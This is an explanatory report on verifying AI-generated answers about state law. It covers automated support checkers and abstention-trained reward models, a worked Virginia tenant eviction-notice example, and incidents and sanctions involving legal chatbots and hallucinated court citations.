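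Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, because all seven were wrong on only eight claims. Majority voting would probably help less than that figure implies. Four or more models were wrong on 158 claims, or 4.7%, so a majority vote would be right on about 95% of claims. That is better than the average model but slightly worse than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

### From court decisions to state codes

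These studies mainly concern citations to court decisions, and Verma leaves out statutes. Citations to a state code are easier to check in some ways. Anyone can look up a section on a free website and find the cited words by subsection instead of page number, so a checker doesn't need a Westlaw subscription. Most sections are also much shorter than a court opinion. A database that leaves out regulations or uncodified laws would still cause false alarms like those in CourtListener.

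The weakness in detecting missing support probably does carry over. When Westlaw's survey tool cited a child support statute as authority for deducting food stamp debts, the statute didn't address the claim, so there was no contradiction to detect. A checker that accepts a page because its topic matches could also accept subsection (b) as support for a rule that is in (d), or in neither.

Statutes add difficulties that these tests don't measure. A claim can depend on a definition in another chapter, or on whether the section was in force on a certain date. An answer such as "Idaho has no such rule" has no supporting section, so to check it, software would have to search the whole code again, with the same risk of missing the rule as the first search. Over half of the original answers in LaborBench's yes/no key are "no".

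### What is left after checking 1,000 claims

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 claims about state law and 5% of them are unsupported. That is 50 bad claims and 950 good ones. Suppose also that the checker performs like the average model in Demir and Canbaz's test when the text does not address a claim. It then flags 84.6% of bad claims (its recall) and 2.2% of good ones (its false-alarm rate):

- Bad claims caught: 50 × 0.846 = 42
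- Bad claims missed: 50 − 42 = 8
- Good claims flagged by mistake: 950 × 0.022 = 21

The software withholds 63 claims, a third of them wrongly. Of the 937 claims that users see, 8 are unsupported, so the error rate falls from 5% to just under 1%.

With subtler errors the results are worse. The first row of this table repeats the calculation above, and the others use the rates that Verma measured for wrong pages in court opinions:

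| Checker | Bad claims caught | Bad claims missed | False alarms | Flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven models, claim not addressed | 42 | 8 | 21 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, wrong page | 30 | 20 | 124 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, wrong page | 18 | 32 | 39 | 68% |

GPT-5.4 catches more errors than Claude Opus 4.6 but raises three times as many false alarms. A reviewer who finds that four out of five flags are mistaken may well stop reading them carefully.

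False alarms also make up a larger share of flags as the system being checked improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the checker in the first row would catch 8 of them but also flag 22 supported claims, so almost three-quarters of its flags would be false.

Withholding a whole answer when any claim is flagged, instead of only that claim, makes this worse. If an answer has ten claims, all supported, and the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.978¹⁰, or 20%, in the first row. At GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate of 13.1%, it is 75%. Real mistakes tend to cluster in difficult answers, so the actual figures would probably be lower.

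### Training a model to decline

A system that declines to answer when it lacks the necessary text leaves fewer errors for a checker to catch. The simplest way to encourage this is to tell the model not to guess. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested this instruction on three models asked for case citations from memory. The share of Llama 3.1 8B's failed answers that gave a specific citation fell from 100% to 63%, while Mistral 7B's fell only from 100% to 98%. None of the three models got noticeably more citations right.

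*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test and training set called LegalRewardBench. A reward model scores each possible answer, and developers can use the scores to train another model or to choose among several answers.

They began with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with the passage needed to answer it. They put six versions of each question to four models, which produced 2,400 answers. Three versions included the needed passage among nine others. The other three left out that passage and everything in the same part of the source.

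Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled the answers in up to four ways:

- whether the model attempted an answer or abstained
- whether the supplied passages supported the answer (faithfulness)
- whether it agreed with the expert's answer (correctness)
- whether it included the essential conditions and exceptions (completeness)

The researchers then compared the answers in pairs. If the needed passage was present, they ranked an attempted answer above an abstention and used the other labels, in the order above, to break ties. If the passage was missing, they ranked an abstention above any attempt. For example, if the question is "What sentence was imposed on the accused?" and the passages don't say, a reply that the context is insufficient ranks above "five years imprisonment". The researchers dropped the remaining ties, which left 1,220 pairs. Training raises the probability that a model assigns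 to the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one.

The score favors short answers because it adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, and each extra token lowers the total. Proper abstentions averaged 12 tokens and unsupported attempts 104, so a model could seem to prefer abstaining just because abstentions are short. Franzone and colleagues rewrote answers to make their lengths more equal. With that change and some general training pairs, Ministral 8B chose the better legal answer 85% of the time, up from 59% before training.

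The answers they collected also show that the four models were worse at abstaining when the passages shared keywords with the question, as passages from a real search do. They correctly declined to answer 95% of the time with random passages but only 74% of the time with passages that shared keywords.

### The 16-point gain on housing law

Franzone and colleagues also tested their trained models on 500 questions from Housing Statute QA. Ministral 8B improved from 54.2% to 70.4%. They present this as evidence that training on Victorian criminal law carries over to American statutes.

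Before training, however, Ministral had favored "yes" for almost every question. It was right on all the questions where the answer was yes and on 0.3% of those where it was no. After training, the figures were 61% and 74%. The model had learned to tell the two apart to some extent, but much of the gain came from no longer favoring "yes" so heavily. Two Qwen models that started slightly lower than Ministral, at 52.8% and 50.8%, improved by only 2.6 and 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

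The result doesn't show whether the model can abstain, because every question came with the right statute and the model had to favor yes or no. The training data was also less Australian than the paper suggests, with 940 pairs on Victorian law and 1,600 general ones.

Completeness determines which answer is preferred in only 38 of the 1,220 legal pairs, and only two of those are in the test set. Training on these pairs gives a model few examples of preferring an answer because it includes an exception.

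### When models write the labels

To see how far the labels depended on GPT-OSS-120B, Franzone and colleagues had three other models label the same answers. The four agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was an abstention. On faithfulness they agreed 84.3% of the time, which seems high, but they labeled most answers "fully supported", so chance alone would produce 74.7%. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the labelers cover:

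(84.3 − 74.7) / (100 − 74.7) = 0.38

That is weak agreement on the most important question for a support checker. Still, 92% of the training pairs stayed the same with the other models' labels, because more than three-quarters of the pairs depend only on abstentions. The researchers acknowledge that no legal experts checked the labels directly.

Even if models agreed strongly with each other, their labels could still be wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three AI judges and three people rate reasoning about European human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the AI judges agreed with each other much more than the people did, but their ratings correlated only weakly with the people's average, at 0.16 to 0.33. This was partly because the three people barely agreed with each other, which made their average a poor standard.

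AI judges do better with narrower questions. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and three AI judges marked 341 specific points in AI research answers. The AI judges matched the majority of the attorneys slightly better than individual attorneys did, with kappas of 0.71–0.73 compared with 0.64. In the South Korean fire-safety test, an AI judge given the official answer agreed with human raters 88% of the time. Chae and colleagues found that nearly all its errors came from being too strict, and that it passed only about 3% of the answers people had marked wrong.

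A checker that works on live questions has no official answer to consult and reads text that another model wrote, and both can make it less accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that GPT-4o, even with the correct analysis, gave AI answers to a Polish legal exam higher marks than the official examiners did and overlooked many of the legal weaknesses they had found. *BenGER* (2026), a German-law test, reports that a newer judge, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed fairly well with human marks for a correct result when people had written the solutions (a correlation of 0.76), but less well when AI had written them (0.62).

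## How does a person check an answer about state law?

Checking software misses some errors, so anyone who plans to act on an AI answer still has to compare it with the law. The Virginia Judicial System's *Best Practices for Using AI in Legal Research*, a page on the state courts' self-help website, directs nonlawyers to a guide that the American Association of Law Libraries announced in June 2026. According to the Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs*, the guide's main checks are finding the law in an official source, confirming that the version is current, making sure any cited cases are still good law, and comparing the official text with the AI system's description.

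Suppose a tenant rents an apartment in Richmond, Virginia. Her rent was due on December 1, 2026, and she hasn't paid it. On December 3, her landlord hands her a written notice demanding the rent within five days. She asks an AI system how much notice a Virginia landlord has to give before filing for eviction, and it replies:

> Virginia landlords must give a five-day written notice before filing for eviction (Va. Code § 55.1-1245(F)). If you haven't paid when the five days are up, the landlord can remove you from the apartment. Virginia does not require landlords to offer a payment plan.

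This answer is invented, but an AI system could easily make the same mistake, because five days was the rule until July 2026. A handbook from the Virginia Department of Housing and Community Development, covering the law as of July 2022, gives tenants "five days, not 14".

### Put the state, date and facts in the question

The tenant named the state but not the date or the reason for the eviction, either of which can change the answer. Under the same section of the code, a tenant who seriously breaks the lease in some other way, such as by damaging the apartment, usually has 21 days to fix the problem, and the lease can't end until at least 30 days after the notice. Boston College Law Library's *Statutory Research* advises readers to find out when the events happened, because an earlier version of the statute may apply.

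A better question would be, "My rent for a Richmond apartment was due on December 1, 2026, and I got a written notice on December 3. How long do I have to pay before my landlord can end the lease and go to court?" She may have to add more facts later, because people often don't know which ones matter until they have read the exceptions.

### Open the section on the legislature's website

The tenant should look up the section number on the Virginia legislature's website, because a link in an AI answer may lead to an unofficial copy or a company's blog.

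The citation is correct. The Code of Virginia has a section titled *Noncompliance with rental agreement; monetary penalty*, and its subsection F covers unpaid rent. But under subsection F, the tenant has 14 days to pay after the landlord serves the notice. A person who stopped checking after finding the section would have missed the error.

*New Law* (2026), from Virginia REALTORS, the state's association of real estate agents, explains that the period rose from five days to 14 on July 1, 2026. A newer handbook from the Virginia Department of Housing and Community Development also describes the change. Someone relying on handbooks would have to notice which edition was newer.

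### Make sure the version is in force

The web page for § 55.1-1245 has three versions of the section. The first is headed "Effective until July 1, 2027", so that version applies to the tenant. The other two take effect later and require a landlord with more than four rental units to offer a payment plan, once per lease, to a tenant who owes no more than a month's rent plus late charges.

A state code's website may show a future version of a section above the one now in force. The Code of Virginia's page for the whole *Virginia Residential Landlord and Tenant Act* does this with § 55.1-1202, which covers how to give notice. Under the 2027 version, a notice about unpaid rent is not effective without a written statement of charges and payments. A tenant who read only that version could wrongly conclude that her landlord's notice was invalid because it had no such statement. Current law governs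 cases filed before July 1, 2027, according to Virginia REALTORS's *New Law Affecting Termination for Nonpayment of Rent* (2026).

Someone disputing a notice from May 2026 would need the old text of § 55.1-1245, which the section's web page no longer displays. According to a research guide from William & Mary Law School, a history note after the section lists the acts that changed it, but Virginia's site warns that these notes may leave out acts that have expired. The 2026 bill from the Virginia General Assembly has both the old and new wording. The formatted version is clearer, because a plain-text copy loses the line through the old word and reads "within five 14 days".

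### Read the definitions, cross-references and exceptions

Subsection F is one paragraph in a long chapter, and other sections define its terms and determine whom it covers. A reader can find those other sections quickly by using a list of the chapter's sections.

Section 55.1-1201 lists the exemptions. One covers people whose main home has been a motel for 90 days or less. The owner can remove them without going to court after giving only five days' written notice. The AI system's claims about notice and removal would be right for them, although it cited the wrong section. The tenant rents an apartment, so this exemption doesn't apply to her.

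Definitions can also matter. "Rent" in this chapter means all money owed under the lease except a security deposit, so a tenant who has paid the monthly rent but not a late fee may still owe "rent". A "written notice" has to follow § 55.1-1202. For example, if the tenant had a housing voucher, the first page of her landlord's notice would need the statewide legal aid phone number and website.

Subsection F also has a cross-reference to § 55.1-1251, which describes a lawsuit called an action for unlawful detainer. If the tenant doesn't pay, the landlord may end the lease and "proceed to obtain possession of the premises as provided in" that section. The AI system left out the lawsuit when it claimed that the landlord could remove the tenant after five days.

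### Look for regulations and court decisions

Federal law may give the tenant more protection. Under the CARES Act of 2020, some landlords can't make a tenant leave until 30 days after a notice to vacate. The Congressional Research Service's *CARES Act Eviction Notice Requirements* (2026) reports that this rule was still in effect in May 2026, though a bill to repeal it was before Congress. The rule covers homes that are in federal housing programs or have federally backed mortgages. Researchers estimated in 2020 that a temporary eviction ban for the same homes covered 28–46% of US rental units, so the tenant could live in one without knowing it.

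Most courts that have considered the question require the landlord to wait 30 days before filing for eviction, but Virginia's do not. Judge Daniel Ortiz wrote for the Virginia Court of Appeals in *Woodrock River Walk LLC v. Lloyd Rice, et al* (2024) that a landlord can file during the 30 days and violates the Act only if an officer carries out the eviction in that time. The Supreme Court of Virginia refused an appeal in *Lloyd Rice, et al. against Woodrock River Walk LLC* (2025).

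The tenant should read the decision itself, because even expert summaries can be wrong. In its discussion of the case, the Congressional Research Service writes that the Act is violated if the court issues the summons within the 30 days, but Ortiz wrote that issuing a summons in that time does not violate the Act. A tenant who relied on the summary could raise a defense in court that Virginia's judges have already rejected.

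The decision also predates the 14-day rule. Ortiz calculated that an eviction for unpaid rent would take at least 26 days:

5 (notice) + 1 (summons) + 10 (wait for a hearing) + 10 (time to appeal) = 26

With 14 days' notice, the total is 35 days, so if a landlord waits for the notice to run out before filing, the 30 days will have passed before an officer can carry out the eviction.

Regulations would matter more if the tenant lived in public housing. Under § 55.1-1201, regulations from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) override the chapter where the two conflict. HUD requires 30 days' notice of unpaid rent before a public housing landlord starts eviction proceedings in court. In February 2026 it issued a rule to revoke this requirement, but in March it changed the revocation to a proposal, according to *Following Lawsuit, HUD Indefinitely Delays Revocation of 30-Day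 Notice Rule* (Bryson, Folwell and Bourque, 2026). A public housing tenant would need to check whether HUD has since made the revocation final.

### Which steps need paid tools

The statutes in this example and the Woodrock decision are all free online. For other decisions, Citation Lookup on CourtListener shows whether a cited case exists and where to read it. A person still has to read the case carefully to tell whether it supports the claim. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains which errors each kind of check can catch.

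To find out whether a court has since overturned or weakened a decision, a reader needs a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated it. The established citators come with paid research subscriptions. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, is building a free one.

Legal Aid Justice Center's *Important VA Cases for Unlawful Detainer Cases* (2024) includes an 1885 ruling that a landlord must demand the exact rent on the day it is due, before sunset. The tenant's notice came two days late by that standard. Before using the ruling in court, she would need to use a citator or ask a lawyer to find out whether it still applies to a modern apartment lease.

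Some law libraries provide the paid tools for free. The Texas State Law Library, for example, lets visitors use Westlaw and Lexis in person.

### Compare the answer with the text

The tenant can now check each claim in the answer:

| AI answer | Law in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five days' notice | 14 days to pay after service of the notice | Out of date |
| "before filing for eviction" | Before the landlord may end the lease and "proceed to obtain possession" | Imprecise |
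| The landlord can remove her | An officer can, after a court case | Wrong |
| No required payment plan | None in this section until July 1, 2027 | Apparently right for now |

She has until December 17 to pay, not December 8. She may have longer, because subsection F requires a 14-day notice and hers gives five days. Virginia REALTORS warns landlords that an outdated form "could create a procedural defect" in an eviction case. That isn't certain, so she would be safer paying by December 17 if she can.

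The second row matters if the landlord goes to court early. Virginia REALTORS explains that current law requires a proper notice before a court orders possession, and that the ban on filing without one starts in July 2027. If a summons arrives on December 9, the tenant can't assume it is void. She should go to the hearing and raise the problem with the notice.

A checklist from the University of Wisconsin Law School recommends keeping a record of the AI tool, the prompts, the date, and which sources the reader did and didn't verify. It also recommends checking for omissions, such as recent amendments and contrary court decisions.

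### Why a "no" is harder to check

The claim about payment plans has no citation, so the tenant has to repeat the search for the rule, as checking software does. She may miss it for the same reason the AI system did.

A "no" is especially suspect when the system found nothing relevant. In the first LaborBench study, by Hariri and Ho, recall in such cases was only 0.12.

A better check uses a different method from the AI system's. The tenant could read the chapter's table of contents and then look in an index to the code under "installments" and "repayment" as well as "payment plan". According to William & Mary's guide, an index often gives more precise results than a full-text search. A practice guide on Virginia landlord-tenant law could also lead her to a rule with an unexpected name.

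Comparing several AI tools is a limited check on an answer. When UNC Law Library tried two survey tools, the tools used different synonyms, and the synonyms even varied from state to state within one survey. A "no" for one state may therefore come from a narrower search than a "yes" for another.

In this example, searching the page for "payment plan" would take the tenant to the future versions of the section. If she overlooked their dates, she would wrongly conclude that the AI system had made a mistake. The chapter also overrides local ordinances on landlords and tenants, so she doesn't need to search Richmond's city code for a local rule. Even after a careful search, she could say only that, as of that date, she had found no such requirement in the places she checked.

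### Checking a 50-state survey by sampling

A survey may have too many answers to check one by one. If an AI system answers 20 questions for each of the fifty states, for example, a lawyer can estimate how reliable the 1,000 answers are by checking a random sample.

If a share *p* of the answers is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* answers contains no errors is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

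(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a lawyer checks *n* randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. This approximation works when the limit is small. The limit is about 10% for 30 answers, 5% for 60 and 1% for 300.

She should sample the "yes" and "no" answers separately, because their error rates can be very different. In the test by Afane and colleagues, about half of the "yes" answers from Westlaw's survey tool were wrong by the original answer key, compared with about one in seven of its "no" answers. A single sample of 60 from the 1,000 answers would include only about 18 "yes" answers. Even if all 18 were right, the limit on the error rate for "yes" answers would be about 17%. To get a limit of 5% for both kinds, she needs to check 60 of each, or 120 in total.

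If she finds one error among 60 answers, the limit rises to about 8%. It is better to find out what caused the error and check every answer that could have the same problem than to correct only that answer, since errors may remain in the ones she didn't check. Drawing new samples until one has no errors would make the result meaningless.

Errors also tend to cluster in particular questions. If half the answers to one of the 20 questions were wrong and all the other answers were right, the overall error rate would be 2.5%, and a random sample of 60 answers from the whole survey would include none of the wrong ones about one time in five. The lawyer should also check a few answers to every question.

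Sampling is not enough when someone will act on individual answers. Even with an error rate below 5%, nearly 50 of 1,000 answers could be wrong, and a company with staff in Ohio needs to know whether the Ohio answer is one of them. The lawyer should check every answer that a client will rely on. A survey of one question across the states has only about fifty answers, so the lawyer should check all of those too.

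The calculation also assumes that the person checking recognizes every error. That assumption is risky for "no" answers, since the Department of Labor's lawyers missed many provisions. If a lawyer searches for the same words as the AI system and finds no errors in 60 "no" answers, both may have missed the same rules.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

EveryLibrary's *Lawyers, Bots, and Query*, an article from a library advocacy group, describes an informal trial in which attorneys put questions they had already researched to the AI tools in Westlaw and Lexis. One attorney asked about abortion restrictions before twelve weeks, rephrased the question several times and got the wrong answer each time. He said that if he hadn't already known the law, he would have passed the error on to a legislator. Another found the tool useful but stressed that its answers need to be verified with independent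 research. The article's author doubts that working this way saves time.

This anecdote covers only a few attorneys, so it can't show how often users generally open the sources or how much time they save. The time saved probably depends on the kind of answer. A correct citation saves the reader from having to find the section, which can take a long time when a statute uses unfamiliar words. The Texas State Law Library's *Best Practices for Using AI in Legal Research* (2026) likewise describes AI as a way to find new sources and citations to explore. The reader still has to read the section, its exceptions and any relevant decisions, and that takes longer if the answer restates the law instead of quoting it. When the answer is "no", checking it properly means repeating most of the original research, so the AI system saves little time.

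Checking a sample saves the most time on surveys, but it only suits people who can accept some errors. If each answer takes 20 minutes to check, all 1,000 would take about 333 hours, while the 120 in the two samples would take 40. The lawyer would save almost 300 hours but leave 880 answers unchecked. That may be acceptable for a first look at how states differ, but not for telling a landlord in each state how many days to put on a notice.

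## What happens when people rely on a wrong answer, and who answers for it?

The tenant in Richmond looked up the statute and found that she had 14 days to pay. Someone who didn't check might take out an expensive loan to pay within five days, or move out before any court had ordered it. Mistakes like these rarely leave a record. Most known cases come from journalists and auditors who tested official chatbots, and from judges who found false citations in court papers.

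### How many people ask AI about the law

Clio's *Legal Trends Report* (2026) reports that 24% of US adults have used AI to answer a legal question and another 40% would consider it. Clio sells software to law firms, including AI tools, so it benefits from a high number, but the figure is plausible. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) is based on a February survey, and the two results together would mean that roughly half of chatbot users have asked a legal question.

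Rev, a transcription company, reports in its *Survey* that 65% of Americans have used a chatbot for legal purposes. That is more than the share who use chatbots at all in Pew's survey. A loose definition of "legal purposes" can't explain the difference, so Rev's respondents were probably keener on technology than the average adult.

Some users take the answers to a lawyer. In *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026), Kansas criminal defense attorney Brandan Davies writes that clients with a single question sometimes send him 20 pages of AI research. He describes a chatbot that cites a Tennessee ruling to someone facing a charge in Kansas. He would then have to find out what the Tennessee court decided and whether Kansas courts follow the same rule, and the client could pay for that time.

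In his other example, a business owner asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a contract, and the chatbot correctly points to the relevant paragraph. But she hasn't mentioned that she agreed by email to wait another week, which could change the advice. A lawyer would ask about that. Someone without a lawyer might cancel the contract and learn about the problem when the supplier sues.

### New York's business chatbot

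In the fall of 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners check city rules, as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services. When reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024, the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and told shops they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

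The city kept the chatbot online (Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot*, Associated Press, 2024) but changed the warning. The earlier warning had mentioned "incorrect, harmful or biased content". In the new one, the city called the chatbot "a beta product" and told users to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal advice (THE CITY, 2024).

Lincoln Daily News' *New York City defends AI chatbot* reports that the chatbot still told store owners they could go cashless, and still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour when it had risen to $16 for 2024. The wage error was a mistake about state law, which sets the minimum wage. The $15 figure had been right when the chatbot launched a few months earlier. An employer who relied on it after the increase would have underpaid a full-time worker by $40 a week, or $2,080 over a year.

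The city later improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. Users also had to accept its limitations before asking anything. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The city had taken it down by February 4.

The reporters' tests show that the chatbot failed on basic questions, but not how often it failed or how many owners acted on its answers. The warning was a weak remedy because the city had built the chatbot to make the rules easy to check, and owners who followed the warning had to go back to the web pages they had hoped to avoid.

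### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's court system built a chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), that covers only probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reports that the project was planned for three months but took well over a year.

AVA uses retrieval and is supposed to answer only from the court's own material. During testing, it told people looking for legal help to try the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, which has no law school. Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts, which gave the project its first grant, said the team had trouble with hallucinations whichever model it used.

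The team wrote 91 test questions, such as which form transfers the title of a dead relative's car. According to Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026), staff recorded and evaluated each answer, and LawDroid, the company building the chatbot, then refined the responses. Repeating the full test took too much staff time, so the team cut it to 16 questions, according to NBC News, or 15, according to Court Leader's Advantage. The shorter list includes common questions, complicated ones, and some that AVA had previously answered wrong.

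It is sensible to rerun that list whenever the underlying model changes, because old mistakes can come back. But the list is a poor measure of overall accuracy. Even if the 16 questions were a random sample and AVA answered them all correctly, its true error rate could be as high as about 17%, by the same calculation a lawyer would use to sample a 50-state survey. Answering 91 random questions without an error would lower that limit to about 3%.

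The court system also lowered its goals. Stacey Marz, its administrative director, had wanted AVA to offer the kind of help that staff give by phone. She told NBC News that the team was not confident a chatbot could do this yet, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. She believes a probate chatbot has to be completely accurate, because a family that acts on a bad answer could be harmed.

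The Alaska Court System opened its *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* in January 2026. The court tells users that AVA may make mistakes and that each answer links to the pages it relied on. AVA cannot tell people what to do in their own case or answer questions about other states' laws. The court keeps transcripts and may invite outside organizations to audit them.

The links lead to the court's explanations of probate law, not to the statutes, so a reader who followed them would not see that an answer relied on a page an amendment had made out of date.

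### What an audit of real conversations found

Testers' made-up questions may be tidier than the ones people actually type. *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot* (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, 2026) examines how the Nevada courts' chatbot for people with family law or probate cases answered its users. A Duke University class worked on the audit with the state's court administrators in spring 2026.

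The class rated the answers from 1,462 user sessions on a five-point scale. An answer got the top rating if it was correct and included a next step the person could take. It got the bottom rating if it was wrong or misleading and might harm someone who followed it. About 46% got the top rating and about 1% got the bottom rating, according to Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026).

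One percent of the sessions would be only about 15, but in family law a bad answer may concern custody of a child or protection from a violent partner. The auditors recommended that the chatbot get better at detecting dangerous situations and suggest calling 911 or child protective services. The ratings describe what an answer might do and can't show what happened to the people who read it. Slightly more than half the answers fall somewhere in the middle and might be harmless but of little use.

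The same class had earlier audited the first six months of a chatbot run by Legal Aid of North Carolina, which agreed to make the report public. As far as the published record shows, few providers have released such an audit. Reviewing months of a chatbot's operation is a better test than asking it a dozen or so questions chosen in advance.

### What the courts have recorded

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It mostly covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material that AI made up. The list had 206 entries in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025). By October 12, 2026, it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company that downloaded the list.

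People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries, and lawyers for 587. The number involving lawyers rose quickly:

| Year | US entries involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

Charlotin's counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. In the United States, 1,492 decisions would be 0.3% of these filings if there were 500,000 of them, and 3% if there were 50,000. For the same reason, the larger number of entries for people without lawyers doesn't show that they make more mistakes per filing.

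The count of decisions is also incomplete. A decision is counted only if someone notices the false material, the judge discusses it more than in passing, and Charlotin finds the decision. He told NPR he suspected there were many more cases. Part of the rise since 2023 may come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder.

Whether anyone notices false material in a court filing can depend on who the opposing party is. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) reports that a former Los Angeles homeowner's lawyers found the false material in the insurer's filings. A tenant with no lawyer might not think to check whether the cases a landlord cites exist.

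The list is probably an even poorer guide to mistakes about statutes. Charlotin describes the typical entry as a fake citation, and a judge can find out within minutes that a case does not exist. But if a party cites a real section of a state code and leaves out its exception, the mistake looks like an ordinary weak argument. The judge may reject it without asking whether AI was involved, in which case the decision would not qualify for the list.

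A false statement of law can also remain in a filing after the fake citation for it is removed. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, a filing included fake cases. A later version dropped them but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported, so a check for fake cases would not have flagged it. The court held that this did not correct the filing and called it a cover-up. The monetary penalty listed for the case, $110,204.38, is the largest among the US entries involving lawyers.

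### What lawyers have to do

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for it, even if software helped write it. In federal civil cases, this duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, a 2024 ethics opinion, requires managers at law firms to set clear policies on generative AI. The amount of checking it calls for depends on the tool and the task.

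Paying for a specialized tool doesn't transfer the duty to the vendor. In the *Farris* case, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI assistant. The federal Sixth Circuit appeals court wrote in April 2026 that the risk remains even when a trusted legal company provides the tool. That seems right, given the error rates Magesh and colleagues measured in such tools.

Penalties vary a lot. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill AI counted 116 marked as having a professional sanction. Another field records money, and the median among the 158 entries with an amount above $1 was $3,000. Courts have often been harder on what a lawyer did after the mistake than on the mistake itself:

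- In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge found bad faith, partly because of their misleading statements to the court, and imposed a $5,000 penalty.
- A Colorado lawyer named Crabill discovered his fake citations before a hearing, didn't tell the court and falsely blamed an intern. He received a suspension of a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.
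- In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit imposed $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.
- In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit imposed $2,500 on each lawyer and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It, too, mentioned the lack of an early admission.

Some courts want legal citations checked before filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This should cover misquoted statutes, since statutes are legal authorities. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI but decided against it, presumably because Rule 11 already imposes most of the same requirements.

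People who represent themselves also sign their filings, and Rule 11 applies to them. They have no law license at risk, but they can lose time, money or the case.

### What providers are responsible for

Providers mostly try to leave the risk with the user. One way is to describe the service as legal information, which explains how the law works, rather than legal advice, which tells a person what to do. States allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice, with some exceptions. AVA's instructions, for example, prohibit any advice about what to do in a case.

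The distinction between information and advice is hard to maintain in conversation. "How much notice must a landlord give?" is a request for information, but a tenant holding a five-day notice will treat the reply as advice. Keith Porcaro, who taught the Duke class, says legal aid organizations' chatbots are presented as providing only information, but people who go to such an organization expect more than that and may disclose sensitive facts.

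A disclaimer may not protect a provider that knows about an error and leaves it in place. Claudia Johnson of Western Washington University, cited in a Thomson Reuters article, warns that known, uncorrected mistakes can have legal and ethical consequences. Her warning could well apply to New York's chatbot, which again said that shops could refuse cash after reporters had published the error. A shop owner who followed that advice would still have broken the law, because American courts rarely accept wrong information from a government office as an excuse.

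Regulators have penalized at least one company for how it marketed an AI legal service. DoNotPay sold a subscription service that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The agency's order, finalized in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. The case was about deceptive advertising, so it doesn't settle whether a customer could recover losses caused by a wrong answer about a statute.

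### When a state uses AI to cut its own rules

A government can also rely on AI when it edits the law, and a mistake then affects everyone the edited rule covered. Hariri and Ho mention one state's claim that it had eliminated a third of its code with AI, though "code" could mean statutes or agency rules.

Section 121.951 of the Ohio Revised Code required agencies to cut the "regulatory restrictions" in their rules by 30% by the middle of 2025. The state counts restrictions by looking for words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibit", so an agency could meet the target without deleting 30% of its text. Meeting the target would not repeal any statutes, because it applied only to agency rules.

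Software can suggest which rules to cut, but Ohio agencies still have to take most changes through a public process that includes the legislature's Joint Committee on Agency Rule Review. Virginia started a similar project in July 2025, when Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered an AI review of state regulations and guidance to find rules that contradict or go beyond the statutes they are based on. Virginia agencies also have to make any changes to the rules themselves.

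The danger in both states is that the software will wrongly report that no statute requires a rule. For example, it might miss a safety inspection requirement that is in another chapter under a different name. The agency might then repeal a rule that it had a legal duty to keep. Someone affected by the rule could catch the mistake during public comment if they knew about the statute. Reviewers who look only at the section the software found would probably miss the mistake.

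### When the alternative is no lawyer

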